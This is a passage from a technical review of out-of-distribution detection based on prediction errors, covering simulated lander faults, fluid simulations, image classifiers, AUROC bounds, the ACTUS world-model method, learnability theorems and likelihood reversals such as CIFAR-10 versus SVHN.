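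### A lunar lander with adjustable faults

The text experiments do not establish how far each domain is from the training data. Simulations can solve this problem because the researcher sets the size of the change. In one test by Mittag and colleagues, the simulator multiplied every change in the lander's state by a constant after the fault began, making each movement larger than the controls should have produced. The score was the raw prediction error described earlier.

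| Movements larger by | AUROC | Normal steps flagged at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.61 | 70% |
| 30% | 0.71 | 56% |
| 60% | 0.83 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.88 | 29% |
| 120% | 0.93 | 17% |

The detector, the lander's controller and the type of fault are the same in every row, so this is the clearest evidence that a smaller shift is harder to detect from prediction error. But the fault also changes where the lander flies, so some of the large errors behind these AUROCs may come from unfamiliar positions and speeds it reaches later, rather than directly from the magnified movement.

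The size of a fault only partly explains how well the detector did. It did worst on delayed sensor readings and on movements magnified only on steps that used the main engine. A delayed reading is still an ordinary reading, and a fault tied to the main engine leaves all the other steps unchanged. With these two faults and the constant and gradual magnifications excluded, the AUROC averaged about 0.95 on the remaining five, which included sensor noise, missing readings and a stuck engine control.

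Three of the other detectors use signals related to running variance or precision:

- One measures how much several trained networks disagree about the next state. Like a forecast variance, this signal is available before the observation arrives. Its average AUROC over the nine faults was 0.72, against 0.87 for the prediction error.
- Another summarizes a recent window with statistics such as means, variances and slopes, and compares them with their usual values. It averaged 0.84, and reached at least 0.998 for noisy, missing and shuffled sensor readings. Variance is only one of its ingredients, so the result doesn't show how well variance would do alone.
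- A cumulative sum adds up deviations above a normal level, which should suit lasting changes. It averaged 0.50, no better than chance, so pooling evidence over time does not guarantee good detection.

All of these results come from one simulated environment and one trained controller.

### One unfamiliar vortex

Measuring prediction error normally requires waiting for the observation. *Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) avoids the wait by training a single model to simulate a physical system forward or backward in time. The model predicts a number of steps forward, then runs the same number of steps backward from its own prediction. A perfect model would return to its starting point, so the distance by which it misses is an estimate of the forward prediction's error. The estimate can fail if errors in the two directions cancel.

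The main test used simulations of a magnetized fluid. Scheinker trained the model on 500 runs with random starting conditions and kept another 50 as ID test data. The OOD data were a single run of the Orszag–Tang vortex, a standard test case for such simulations. After 5 and 10 steps, the vortex had a larger round-trip error than any of the 50 ID runs, which gives an AUROC of 1.0. At intermediate depths, the AUROC fell to between 0.64 and 0.88 because the ID errors had by then grown almost as large as the vortex's. The average error over the whole run gave an AUROC of 0.98.

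With one OOD item, the AUROC is the share of ID items that score lower, so 0.98 means that the vortex scored higher than 49 of the 50 ID runs. The conformal p-value for the top rank is 1/51, or about 0.02, so this is reasonable evidence that the vortex is unusual. It does not show how the score would rank a second unfamiliar flow, near or far.

Scheinker also tried a signal closer to a forecast variance, the spread among five randomly sampled predictions. On ID runs, the spread tracked the true error closely. Their rank correlation after 20 steps was 0.98, slightly above the round-trip error's 0.97. On the vortex, the spread after five steps was lower than on any ID run, giving an AUROC of 0.00, and at other depths the AUROC was no higher than 0.50. The five predictions agreed with one another but were all wrong. After five steps, a detector that used the inverse of this spread as its precision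 would have assigned the vortex higher precision than any ID run.

This is a single case, but it shows that a variance can track errors almost perfectly on familiar data and still fail on the first unfamiliar example. The round-trip error is also less informative on some data than on others. Its rank correlation with the true error at a fixed depth was about 0.8 for videos of faces, 0.3 to 0.6 for another turbulent fluid, and 0.11 for a simulated layer of mixing gas. Scheinker measured an AUROC for OOD detection only on the magnetized fluid, where these correlations were highest.

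### Image classifiers

The largest controlled comparison of near and far shifts involves image classifiers, which don't predict the next observation. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 classifiers that had the same architecture and learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, but with different training methods. The detectors used signals such as the classifier's confidence or the distance between internal features.

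Krumpl and colleagues sorted eight OOD datasets into four groups. The near and far groups contain images of objects outside ImageNet's categories, with the far group less similar in meaning to ImageNet's images. The extreme group contains handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, which also look very different from photographs. The synthetic group contains artificial images that imitate problems such as sensor failures.

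Detection varied more across models and detectors on extreme and synthetic shifts than on near ones, so a large visual difference didn't ensure consistently good detection. The choice of detector and training method therefore mattered more for the extreme images.

Averaged over all the detectors, detection AUROC tended to rise with classification accuracy up to 76%, the standard network's accuracy, and then declined slightly. This happened in all four groups. Krumpl and colleagues found that some training methods that improve accuracy, such as blending pairs of training images, also compress the network's internal features and make ID and OOD images overlap more.

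Nobody has shown that prediction-error detectors depend on training to the same degree. If they do, the perplexity results for Pythia-160M may not hold even for another model with the same design and training data.

### The results by signal

| Signal | ID data | OOD data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in running precision | – | – | No test found |
| Perplexity of observed text (*AP-OOD*) | The Pile | Tweets | 0.99 |
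| | | Long-COVID articles and hospital records | 0.90 and 0.86 |
| | | 4chan posts and annual reports | 0.65 and 0.48 |
| Perplexity of generated summaries (*AP-OOD*) | BBC news | Other news | 0.42 and 0.53 |
| | | Reddit posts and dialogues | 0.83 and 0.78 |
| Raw prediction error (Mittag and colleagues) | Normal lunar landings | Movements 15% to 120% larger | 0.61 to 0.93 |
| Disagreement between networks (Mittag and colleagues) | Normal lunar landings | Nine faults | 0.72 on average |
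| Round-trip error (Scheinker) | 50 simulated fluid runs | One vortex | 1.00 early, 0.64 to 0.88 at intermediate depths |
| Spread of five predictions (Scheinker) | 50 simulated fluid runs | One vortex | 0.00 to 0.50 |

The table supports the first half of the hypothesis, that prediction errors often grow when data differ enough from the training data. It doesn't settle whether falling precision is a good way to detect that growth, the second half, because the AUROC of precision could be higher or lower than that of the raw error.

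Precision could do worse because it misses constant offsets, or better because a running estimate pools many steps, while the lander's AUROCs are for single steps. For the 15% magnification, an AUROC of 0.61 corresponds to a gap of about 0.39 standard deviations between the mean faulty and normal scores, if both are Gaussian with equal variance. Averaging 30 independent steps would raise the AUROC to about 0.93. Errors at neighboring steps are usually correlated, so the real gain would be smaller, by an amount that has to be measured experimentally.

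That experiment would take little work because Mittag and colleagues have published their code, trained controller and results. Adding a detector requires writing two functions, one that fits it to normal episodes and one that scores new episodes. A detector that tracks each dimension's error variance could be added this way, and its AUROC would be directly comparable with those of the eight existing detectors.

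## Why small differences in error statistics are hard to detect

The lunar lander's prediction errors revealed a fault that made each movement 120% larger much better than one that made it 15% larger. A detector based on prediction errors can miss a shift for three different reasons:

- The domains overlap. If the robot moves to a second warehouse with the same floor and the same crates, most of its readings could have come from either building.
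- The domains differ, but the model's errors don't. On a new route, the robot may reach speeds that are absent from its training data, and the model may still predict every reading as well as before.
- The errors differ in only a few dimensions. A worn gripper might affect one motor current while the other 63 channels behave normally.

When domains overlap, the detector needs more data for each decision. When the errors are the same across domains, it needs a signal other than the errors. When only a few dimensions change, it needs a score that gives those dimensions more weight.

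### A score can only lose information

The detector turns 64 readings into 64 errors, squares them and adds them up. According to the *data-processing inequality*, no such calculation can add information about where the data came from, and each of these steps discards some. Subtracting the prediction removes the level of the readings, squaring removes the signs of the errors, and adding removes the information about which channel each error came from.

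The *total variation distance* between two domains is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. An alarm is an event, so the share of OOD items that a detector flags can exceed the share of ID items it flags by at most this distance. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) reviews this limit for software that tries to recognize machine-written text. The distance between the two domains' scores can't exceed the distance between their original readings, because any event defined by the score, such as "the total is above 83.7", is also an event defined by the readings. *The Quality of the Covariance Selection Through Detection Problem and AUC Bounds* (2016) gives a similar inequality for another measure of difference, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and derives an upper limit on AUROC from it.

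If the total variation distance is *V*, no score can have an AUROC above

1/2 + *V* − *V*²/2.

For *V* = 0.1, the upper limit on AUROC is about 0.60. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) treats this limit as the AUROC of the best possible detector, but for some pairs of domains even the best score has a lower AUROC.

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) gives an example that shows both the limit and the loss of information. Suppose a model makes two errors at each step, and on familiar data they are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. In the new domain, the sizes of the errors are distributed as before, but the two errors always have the same sign. As in the earlier example of a changed correlation, the weighted squared error can't detect this change, so its AUROC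 is 0.5.

A score that checks whether the signs match does better than the weighted squared error. The signs match at every OOD step and at half of the ID steps, so the AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. No score can do better on a single step, although the formula would allow 0.875 for the *V* of 0.5 here. Over ten steps, the signs all match in only 1 in 1,024 ID windows on average, so the sign check separates OOD from ID windows almost perfectly. The weighted squared error still has an AUROC of 0.5, whatever the window length.

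### Different data, same errors

A model's average squared error can also stay the same because two changes offset each other. This error is the variance of the noise that no model could predict, plus the average squared gap between the model's prediction and the best possible one. Suppose the motor current has a noise variance of 0.04 in the home warehouse, and the model's predictions there are as good as possible. In a new building, a smoother floor reduces the noise variance to 0.03, but the model's predictions are now 0.1 away from the best possible ones. They are too high about as often as too low, so the mean error stays near zero. The average squared error is still 0.03 + 0.1² = 0.04, and the precision is still 1/0.04 = 25.

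*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) writes the average of −log *p* in a new domain as the sum of the domain's entropy, which measures how unpredictable the data are even for a perfect model, and the KL divergence, which measures how far the model is from the true distribution. Suppose a language model has zero divergence on familiar text, which has an entropy of 3.0 nats per token. Its perplexity is then about 20. In a new domain with an entropy of 2.4 and a divergence of 0.6, the perplexity is the same, because the more predictable text offsets the model's much worse fit.

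When a model works with latent states, the information needed to detect an out-of-distribution input can disappear before there are any errors to measure. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about this for classifiers trained on a single domain. It separates domain features, which might show that an image is an X-ray, from class features, which might show the disease. The theorem assumes that the two are independent and that training compresses the image as far as possible while keeping what the labels require. The network's internal representation then contains no information about the domain features, because they never vary in training and keeping them would use capacity without helping to predict a label.

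Real training may not compress this far. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to partial compression and show that detection is unreliable when the summary contains little information about the domain. In their experiments, models trained on medical images had a 53% false-positive rate at 95% detection on handwritten digits, which look nothing like medical images.

They also compared two kinds of internal summary across several single-domain datasets:

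| Source of the summary | False-positive rate, images from other domains | False-positive rate, new classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Network fine-tuned on the single domain | 38.9% | 61.8% |
| Network pretrained on varied images and left unchanged | 0.9% | 79.7% |

The unchanged network detected foreign domains almost perfectly but was worse at detecting new classes, so Yang and colleagues propose using it as a first filter, followed by a detector based on the fine-tuned network. The theorem is about classifiers, but models that predict the next latent state may have a similar weakness, because a feature that never varies in training can't help them predict anything else.

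### A 5% rise in error variance

Overlap is easiest to calculate for Gaussian errors. Suppose all errors are independent with mean zero, and the detector has scaled them so that their variance is 1 on familiar data. In the new domain the variance is *r* in every dimension. A squared error then has mean 1 and variance 2 on familiar data, and mean *r* and variance 2*r*² in the new domain. For the sum of *N* squared errors, these become:

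| | Mean of the sum | Variance of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | *N* | 2*N* |
| New domain | *rN* | 2*r*²*N* |

The difference between a random OOD sum and a random ID sum has mean (*r* − 1)*N* and variance 2*N*(1 + *r*²). When *N* is large, both sums are roughly Gaussian, and the probability that the difference is positive is

AUROC ≈ Φ((*r* − 1) · √(*N* / (2(1 + *r*²)))).

For the robot's 64 channels, *N* is 64 for one step and 3,200 for fifty steps:

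| Variance ratio *r* | AUROC, one step | AUROC, fifty steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1.2 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| 1.05 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 1.01 | 0.52 | 0.61 |

No other score would do better here, because the two distributions overlap. Paplhám and colleagues describe the likelihood ratio as the best possible score, and with these errors it ranks windows in exactly the same order as the sum of squares whenever *r* is above 1.

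More data helps, but the amount needed grows quickly as the difference shrinks. When *r* is close to 1, the expression inside Φ is about (*r* − 1)√*N*/2, so halving the rise in variance quadruples the number of errors needed for the same AUROC. An AUROC of 0.9 requires about 43 errors at *r* = 1.5, 2,760 at *r* = 1.05 and 66,000 at *r* = 1.01. The robot would collect these in one step, about 4 seconds and just under two minutes, respectively. Correlations between neighboring steps would lengthen these times.

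Pooling also helps when errors aren't Gaussian. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* shows that, for any two distributions that are not identical, enough independent samples can bring the best possible AUROC as close to 1 as required. But *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* points out that such results assume single, known distributions with many independent samples from each.

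### Why longer windows may not help

Documents violate that assumption because, in every domain, some are harder to predict than others. A legal contract full of standard phrases produces small prediction errors throughout, while a collection of slang produces large ones. Reading more of the same document gives a more accurate estimate of its error variance but no information about how much documents differ from one another.

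Suppose each document has its own error variance, and the logarithms of these variances are Gaussian with standard deviation *s*. With *s* = 0.3, about two-thirds of documents have a variance between 0.74 and 1.35 times the median. In a new domain, the variances are all *r* times as large, which adds ln *r* to each logarithm and leaves *s* unchanged.

If the detector could read an unlimited amount of each document, it would know the document's variance exactly. The log variances in the two domains would still overlap, with a gap of ln *r* between their means and a standard deviation of *s* in each. The AUROC of a score based on error variance therefore can't exceed about

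Φ(ln *r* / (*s*√2)).

For *r* = 1.05 and *s* = 0.3, this is Φ(0.049/0.424), or 0.55.

A limited number of errors adds some estimation noise. The logarithm of a variance estimated from *N* independent errors has a noise variance of about 2/*N*, so the full formula is Φ(ln *r* / √(2(*s*² + 2/*N*))). For *r* = 1.05 it gives:

| Spread between documents, *s* | AUROC, 64 errors per document | AUROC, 3,200 errors | AUROC, no limit |
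|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Fifty times as much data raises the AUROC from 0.58 to 0.92 when documents are all alike, but by less than 0.01 when they vary with a spread of 0.3. At this spread, the AUROC for detecting even a 50% increase in variance is limited to 0.83, although the robot could detect the same increase in a single step with an AUROC of 0.94.

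Averaging the log variances of *M* documents from the same source divides the spread by √*M*, so more documents would help even where longer ones don't. At *r* = 1.05 and *s* = 0.3, reaching an AUROC of 0.9 takes about 125 documents, all from the same domain. That may be practical for monitoring a stream of hospital records, but not for deciding whether to trust a model on one record.

Separate reference statistics for contracts and chat logs, like those for the two warehouses, would also reduce the spread.

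### One changed channel among 64

The calculation so far assumed that the variance changes in every dimension. A change in only one dimension is much harder to detect in the total, because the other 63 add noise but no signal.

When heavier crates raise the variance of the motor-current errors from 0.04 to 0.16, the ratio for this channel is 4. A score that uses only the motor current has an AUROC of 0.70 after one step and above 0.999 after fifty. A score that sums the weighted squared errors of all 64 channels rises by only 3 on average, from 64 to 67, while its standard deviation on familiar data is about 11, so its AUROC is lower, at 0.57 after one step and about 0.9 after fifty. In a latent state with 2,000 dimensions, the AUROC after one step would be 0.51.

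Precision weighting does not remove this dilution, because each unchanged dimension still adds as much to the score, on average, as the changed one did before the shift. It does keep the score sensitive to dimensions that normally vary very little. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) proves that unweighted distances between internal features barely respond to changes in such dimensions. For example, a shift of 0.03 in a dimension with a variance of 0.0001 adds only 0.0009 to the unweighted squared distance, but 9 to the precision-weighted one.

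Adding a small constant to each variance keeps precisions finite but can undo this advantage. With a constant of 0.01, the same shift adds only about 0.09. *Beyond the Class Subspace* makes this point about the Mahalanobis distance, the full-covariance distance used earlier on text embeddings, because designers commonly add such a constant to its covariance matrix.

The reference statistics are also harder to estimate when there are many dimensions. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) ran a simulation in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*. They drew familiar data from two Gaussian clusters with 2,000 dimensions and placed an unfamiliar cluster 8 standard deviations from the nearer one. This distance was spread evenly over all the dimensions, so the mean shifted by only 0.18 standard deviations in each. With 1,000 training points per cluster,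 the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of about 0.5, while a method that compares each point with its nearest neighbors stayed above 0.8. With 10,000 points per cluster, the gap between the two methods was much smaller.

The cause was the covariance matrix, which has about two million separate entries to estimate from 2,000 points. Errors in these estimates increase the measured distance between ordinary test data and the training data, so an unfamiliar item must be even farther away to stand out. In a second simulation with the same number of dimensions, Maciejewski and colleagues found that unfamiliar points were recognizable only beyond a distance of about 62 with 5,000 training points, and 50 with 20,000. With a perfectly known covariance, familiar points lie at a distance of about 45. Domains that are far from the training data by this measure therefore remain detectable, but near ones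 do not.

Estimating a separate precision for each dimension takes far less data than estimating the full covariance, because each precision depends on only one variance. But on real image features, Maciejewski and colleagues found that none of the variants they compared was always best, and unweighted distances sometimes beat distances that used the full covariance.

### ACTUS: testing only where a shift can appear

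If a designer knows what kind of shift to expect, the detector can ignore the dimensions that such a shift wouldn't affect. *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps, using a world model with fixed weights that plans a robot's movements from camera images by predicting the next latent state.

The shifts alter commands before they reach the motors. A command to move right might send the robot slightly upward, or only half as far. The model predicts the result of the original command, so an altered command produces a prediction error.

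The obvious score is the *residual energy*, which adds up the squared errors over a window after weighting them by the inverse of their covariance on normal runs. This is the precision-weighted squared error with correlations included. Li and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, its average differs from that of a perfectly calibrated model by four terms. In the simplest case, with one direction of shift, the difference per transition (one executed block of commands) is

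*b*² + 2*bδ* + *h*(*δ*) + *δ*².

Here *δ* is the size of the shift and *b* is the model's own bias, meaning the amount by which it already misjudges commands on normal runs. Both are in units of the model's normal error. The terms come from different sources:

- *b*² comes from the bias alone and is present without any shift.
- 2*bδ* comes from the bias and the shift together, and can be positive or negative.
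- *h*(*δ*) appears because the model's errors depend on how far the robot moves. It is zero for a pure rotation of the commands, but negative if the shift makes the robot move less.
- *δ*² comes from the shift alone. It is the only term that increases with every kind of shift, and it is tiny when the shift is small.

With a bias of 0.5 and no change in *h*, a shift of 0.2 raises the energy by 0.24, while a shift of −0.2 lowers it by 0.16 because it partly cancels the bias. Calibration on normal runs removes both terms that contain *b*, but halving the shift still quarters its contribution.

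The method, called ACTUS, uses the world model to calculate how the prediction would change if the command were slightly rotated, stretched or otherwise altered. It considers *K* = 4 alterations for movements in a plane (rotation, overall gain, uneven gain and shear) and six for movements in space (three gains and three rotations). Each alteration gives one direction in the latent space where a shift would appear. ACTUS weights the errors by their precision, measures how far they point in each direction, adds up the results over the window, and then squares the sums. Because the squaring comes last, errors that consistently point the same way accumulate instead of being lost in the noise.

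On normal data, the resulting score follows a chi-square distribution with *K* degrees of freedom, which has mean *K* and variance 2*K*. A shift raises the mean to *K* + *L* and the variance to 2*K* + 4*L*. The strength *L* is the number of transitions times *δ*², divided by a correction for errors that vary more than independent noise would. The difference between a shifted and a normal score then has mean *L* and variance 4(*K* + *L*), so

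AUROC ≈ Φ(*L* / (2√(*K* + *L*))).

For *L* = 3.6 and *K* = 4, the AUROC is 0.74. Testing for the same shift in all 192 dimensions of a latent state would raise *K* to 192 and lower the AUROC to 0.55. The residual energy has an even lower AUROC, 0.51 over 20 transitions, because it squares the errors at every transition before adding them, which gives it 20 × 192 = 3,840 degrees of freedom.

### Results on 254 shifts

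Li and colleagues tested 254 shifts on three simulated tasks: 124 on PushT (pushing a block), 70 on TwoRoom (navigation), and 60 on a task with a robot arm and cubes. Most were rotations of up to 45 degrees, gains between 0.5 and 1.25, or combinations of these. They deliberately set some shifts close to the formula's predicted detection limit.

With windows of 20 transitions, the measured AUROC was always within 0.05 of the value given by the formula. On the weakest shifts in each setting, the residual energy had an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60. The ACTUS score beat the residual energy by up to 0.38. It beat the strongest competitor by 0.04 to 0.21, except where the shifts were so large that every method detected them. The competitors included detectors trained on labeled examples of the shifts, but these matched the ACTUS score only on the strongest shifts.

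Because the shifts were small and known, this is unusually direct evidence that the residual energy obscures information the errors still contain. Both scores used the same frozen model, errors and precision weights, so the gain came from choosing the directions. However, precision was only a fixed weight, so the experiment did not test whether a drop in precision would reveal the shifts.

The method also worked on a second world model without retuning. All 113 shifts there raised an alarm, and none of the held-out normal runs did. On a real robot arm, Li and colleagues turned the base joint by 10 degrees in a way the joint sensors couldn't detect. ACTUS estimated a rotation of 10.1 degrees from wrist-camera images. Correcting for this estimated rotation reduced the arm's typical reaching error from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm, about as much as the arm varies when it repeats the same movement.

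### When normal sessions already differ

Even this more selective score has a limit like the one for documents. A robot's camera or motors may behave slightly differently after each setup, which resembles a small shift. Li and colleagues prove that data from one session can't reveal a shift smaller than the normal variation between sessions, however many runs the detector pools.

This is because *L* stops growing. For a shift of one standard deviation of the session differences, *L* can't exceed 1, and with *K* = 4 the AUROC can't exceed about 0.59. For a shift of two standard deviations, the limits are 4 and 0.76.

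A reference from the same session removes this obstacle, because the session's peculiarities then affect both sides of the comparison. On the real arm, the researchers compared each estimate with normal runs from the same session. For text, a detector could similarly compare a document with its own beginning, but only if the beginning is known to be in-distribution. If the whole document comes from a new domain, the baseline does too, so the comparison will not reveal the shift.

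### The need for a known family of shifts

ACTUS assumes that the designer can list the possible shifts in advance as a small family of changes to the commands. This is possible for a robot's motors, but there is no comparable list of the ways one kind of text can differ from another.

A disturbance outside the family of known shifts may produce errors in directions that the score ignores. To catch these, ACTUS can check the energy left after subtracting the part those shifts explain. But this remainder sums over nearly all the dimensions, so small changes are hard to detect in it, just as they are in the full residual energy.

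The principle is much older than world models. Wang and Chan, in *Asymptotic Local Approach in Fault Detection with Faults Modeled by Neurofuzzy Networks*, applied it to a network with eight weights. They multiplied each prediction error by the output's sensitivity to each weight, summed the products for each weight over a window, and tested the eight sums together against a chi-square threshold of 15.5. In a simulation, the test detected changes of 10% to 20% in the system's parameters and a small constant error in its sensor. Like ACTUS, it is sensitive to changes that resemble a change in something the model already represents.

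### What the impossibility theorems assume

Several theorems prove that, under specific conditions, no detector can work for every possible new domain. People sometimes treat them as if they applied to OOD detection in general.

The most direct result concerns a single score for a single item. Zhang and colleagues prove that for any such score, even one that uses exact knowledge of the ID distribution, there are OOD distributions on which it does no better than guessing. The proof moves probability between items that share a score, which changes the distribution of the data but not the distribution of the scores. The domain in which errors always share a sign is one example.

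The theorem requires only that different items can have the same score, which is nearly always true when a detector reduces 64 numbers to one. It doesn't show that these undetectable domains occur in practice, and another score may detect them easily. A claim about detection therefore means little until the researcher specifies which new domains matter.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that perfect detection from single items is impossible when the domains overlap. In that case, a more accurate model can be a worse detector. They treated one trained image model as the true source of the ID data and trained a second, less accurate model on 40,000 images generated by the first. The task was to distinguish the generated images from photographs of celebrities. Likelihoods from the first model gave an AUROC of 0.96, and those from the second gave 0.98. The second model assigned lower likelihoods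 than the first to both kinds of image, but the drop was larger for the photographs.

However, they doubt that overlap explains the well-known failures of image models, since house numbers would not be expected in a collection of animal and vehicle images. They attribute the failures to small errors in the models. For example, a million familiar items might be equally likely, but a model might wrongly spread 1% of the probability evenly over 10,000 unfamiliar items. The model would then assign each unfamiliar item a slightly higher probability than any familiar one. The average log-probability on familiar data would fall only from −13.8155 to −13.8256, so tests on that data would hardly reveal the error.

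Other theorems concern whether an algorithm can learn to detect OOD data from ID training data alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) call detection learnable if, with enough training data, the algorithm comes close to the best possible result for every pair of ID and OOD distributions in a given collection. They prove that this is impossible if the collection contains all pairs. One obstacle is that the two distributions can overlap. The best decision about an item that could come from either one depends on how common OOD items are, and ID data contain no information about that.

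AUROC doesn't depend on how common OOD items are, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove a similar theorem for it in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. Suppose, for example, that the robot normally spends half its time driving and half lifting. In one new domain it only drives, and in another it only lifts. A score that ranks driving as more unfamiliar has an AUROC of 0.75 on the first domain and 0.25 on the second. Reversing the ranking swaps these values. Each domain has a score that reaches 0.75, but no single score reaches it on both, and the training data can't show which domain the robot will encounter.

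Fang and colleagues show that detection can be unlearnable even when ID and OOD data never overlap, if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the available detectors have limited flexibility. The ID sample alone doesn't show exactly where the familiar region ends. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends this result to detectors of unlimited flexibility, even when the amount of training data is allowed to depend on the particular domains.

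Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that modest extra assumptions make detection learnable. It is enough for every OOD item to be at least some fixed distance from the ID data. If the two domains don't overlap but may come arbitrarily close, it is enough for either the ID or the OOD data to have a smooth probability density. They suggest that real datasets may have such properties, which would explain why detectors often work in practice.

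These positive results require the distance condition to hold for the data the detector receives. The robot's readings in two buildings may be far enough apart to satisfy that condition while its prediction errors overlap almost completely. In that case, the guarantee covers a detector that receives the readings but not one that receives only the errors.

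## When unfamiliar data produce smaller errors

A new domain can be easier to predict than the training data. If the robot moves to a building with smooth floors and spends most of the day parked, its readings barely change, and a model trained in a busy warehouse may predict them with unusually small errors. The error variances then fall, so the precisions rise, and the AUROC drops below 0.5 because the detector scores the new building's data as more familiar than the warehouse's.

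Suppose the error variance falls by 20% in all 64 channels, which raises the motor current's precision from 25 to about 31. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, the weighted squared error has an AUROC of 0.19 for single steps and practically 0 for windows of 30 steps. Longer windows helped to detect a small rise in variance, but here they make unfamiliar data score lower than familiar data more consistently.

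A technical fault can also make data easier to predict. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (Bomatter and Gouk, 2026) describes mismatched sampling rates as surprisingly common in work with brain-wave recordings. When a model built for 100 readings a second receives a recording with 200, the signal is smoother from one reading to the next, so the next reading is usually easier to predict.

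Repetitive text has the same effect on perplexity. In the earlier example, familiar text had an entropy of 3.0 nats per token and the model fitted it perfectly. If a new domain has an entropy of 2.0 and the model's divergence from it is 0.6, the average of −log *p* is 2.6. The perplexity falls from about 20 to about 13, although the model fits the new text worse.

### House numbers and the variance argument

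The best-known reversal involves models that assign a likelihood to a whole image. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained such models on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested them on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They reported negative log-likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower value means a more likely image. One model, Glow, averaged 3.46 on new CIFAR-10 images and 2.39 on house numbers. Images of a single constant color scored even lower, at 0.59.

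The reversal occurred in only one direction. A Glow model trained on house numbers did not assign a higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 than to house numbers. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models changed almost nothing.

Glow computes likelihoods by transforming images into noise, not by predicting observations, but the same reversal occurred with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the preceding ones. PixelCNN's negative log-likelihood is a total prediction error in the same sense as a language model's perplexity.

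Nalisnick and colleagues explained the result with an approximation. Near the average image, they replaced the log-likelihood with a quadratic curve, and they assumed that both datasets have the same average image. For a simplified version of Glow, the average log-likelihood of house numbers minus that of CIFAR-10 is then about

(12.3*a*₁² + 6.5*a*₂² + 14.5*a*₃²) / (2*σ*²).

The numbers 12.3, 6.5 and 14.5 are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's total pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in the three color channels. *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃ depend on the network's weights, and *σ*² is the variance of the noise distribution. Because squares can't be negative, SVHN's house numbers are at least as likely under the model as CIFAR-10's images, whatever weights training finds. In the paper's phrase, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and less variance.

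To test the explanation, the researchers moved all pixel values toward mid-gray, which reduces their variance. The likelihood rose for both datasets. The researchers call the approximation crude, and the formula covers only the simplified Glow. However, the variances also predicted the ordering of likelihoods for a model trained on the more varied ImageNet photographs.

A more accurate model doesn't reliably solve the problem. In their critique of OOD detection methods, Li and colleagues gradually replaced the fitted covariance in a Mahalanobis detector with the identity matrix, which gives every dimension equal weight. With each step, the model fitted the ID data less well but detection improved.

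### Distance to the center and spread around it

A short identity shows when a weighted squared distance will reverse. Let *m* be the mean of the reference data, *P* the inverse of their covariance matrix, *c* the center of a new group of items and *C* the group's own covariance matrix. For an item *z* from the group,

average of (*z* − *m*)ᵀ*P*(*z* − *m*) = (*c* − *m*)ᵀ*P*(*c* − *m*) + tr(*PC*),

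where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The center term measures how far the group's center is from the reference mean, and the spread term measures how widely the items scatter around their own center. To prove the identity, write *z* − *m* as (*z* − *c*) + (*c* − *m*) and expand the square. The cross term averages to zero because the deviations from a group's own center do. For prediction errors in a single channel, this gives the earlier formula, (error variance + mean error²) / reference variance.

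The center can therefore move away while the average distance falls. Suppose there are two independent channels, each with mean 0 and variance 1 on familiar data. The center of the new group is one standard deviation away, but the variance in each channel is only 0.25:

| Group | Center term | Spread term | Average squared distance | AUROC if Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar data | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
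| Center moved, variance 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| Center moved, variance 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.61 |
| Center unmoved, variance 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.20 |

Small changes in many channels can produce a stronger reversal. If the mean error shifts by a quarter of a standard deviation in each of the robot's 64 channels while the variances fall by 20%, the average score falls from 64 to 55.2, and the AUROC for one step is about 0.28. A detector can still find the shift in the mean by averaging the errors before squaring them. Over 30 independent steps, the resulting score averages 171, compared with 64 for familiar data.

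### Nine features of a language model's trajectory

*Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) found this pattern in language models. Its main score is a distance between summaries of internal states. This distance has the same form as a precision-weighted error with correlations included, so the study is relevant here even though it does not test the precision of prediction errors.

The internal state of a language model changes from layer to layer as it processes a text, and the sequence of states is the text's trajectory. Saghir summarized each trajectory with nine numbers:

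- the average and the minimum similarity in direction between the states of adjacent layers
- the amount of change in direction over the last third of the layers, and its ratio to the change over the first third
- the trend across layers in how widely the states of different tokens spread out, and how much that spread varies between layers
- the average alignment between the outputs of each layer's two main components (attention and a feed-forward network), and the change in attention's share of their combined size between the first and last thirds
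- the similarity in direction between two adjacent layers about a sixth of the way through the network

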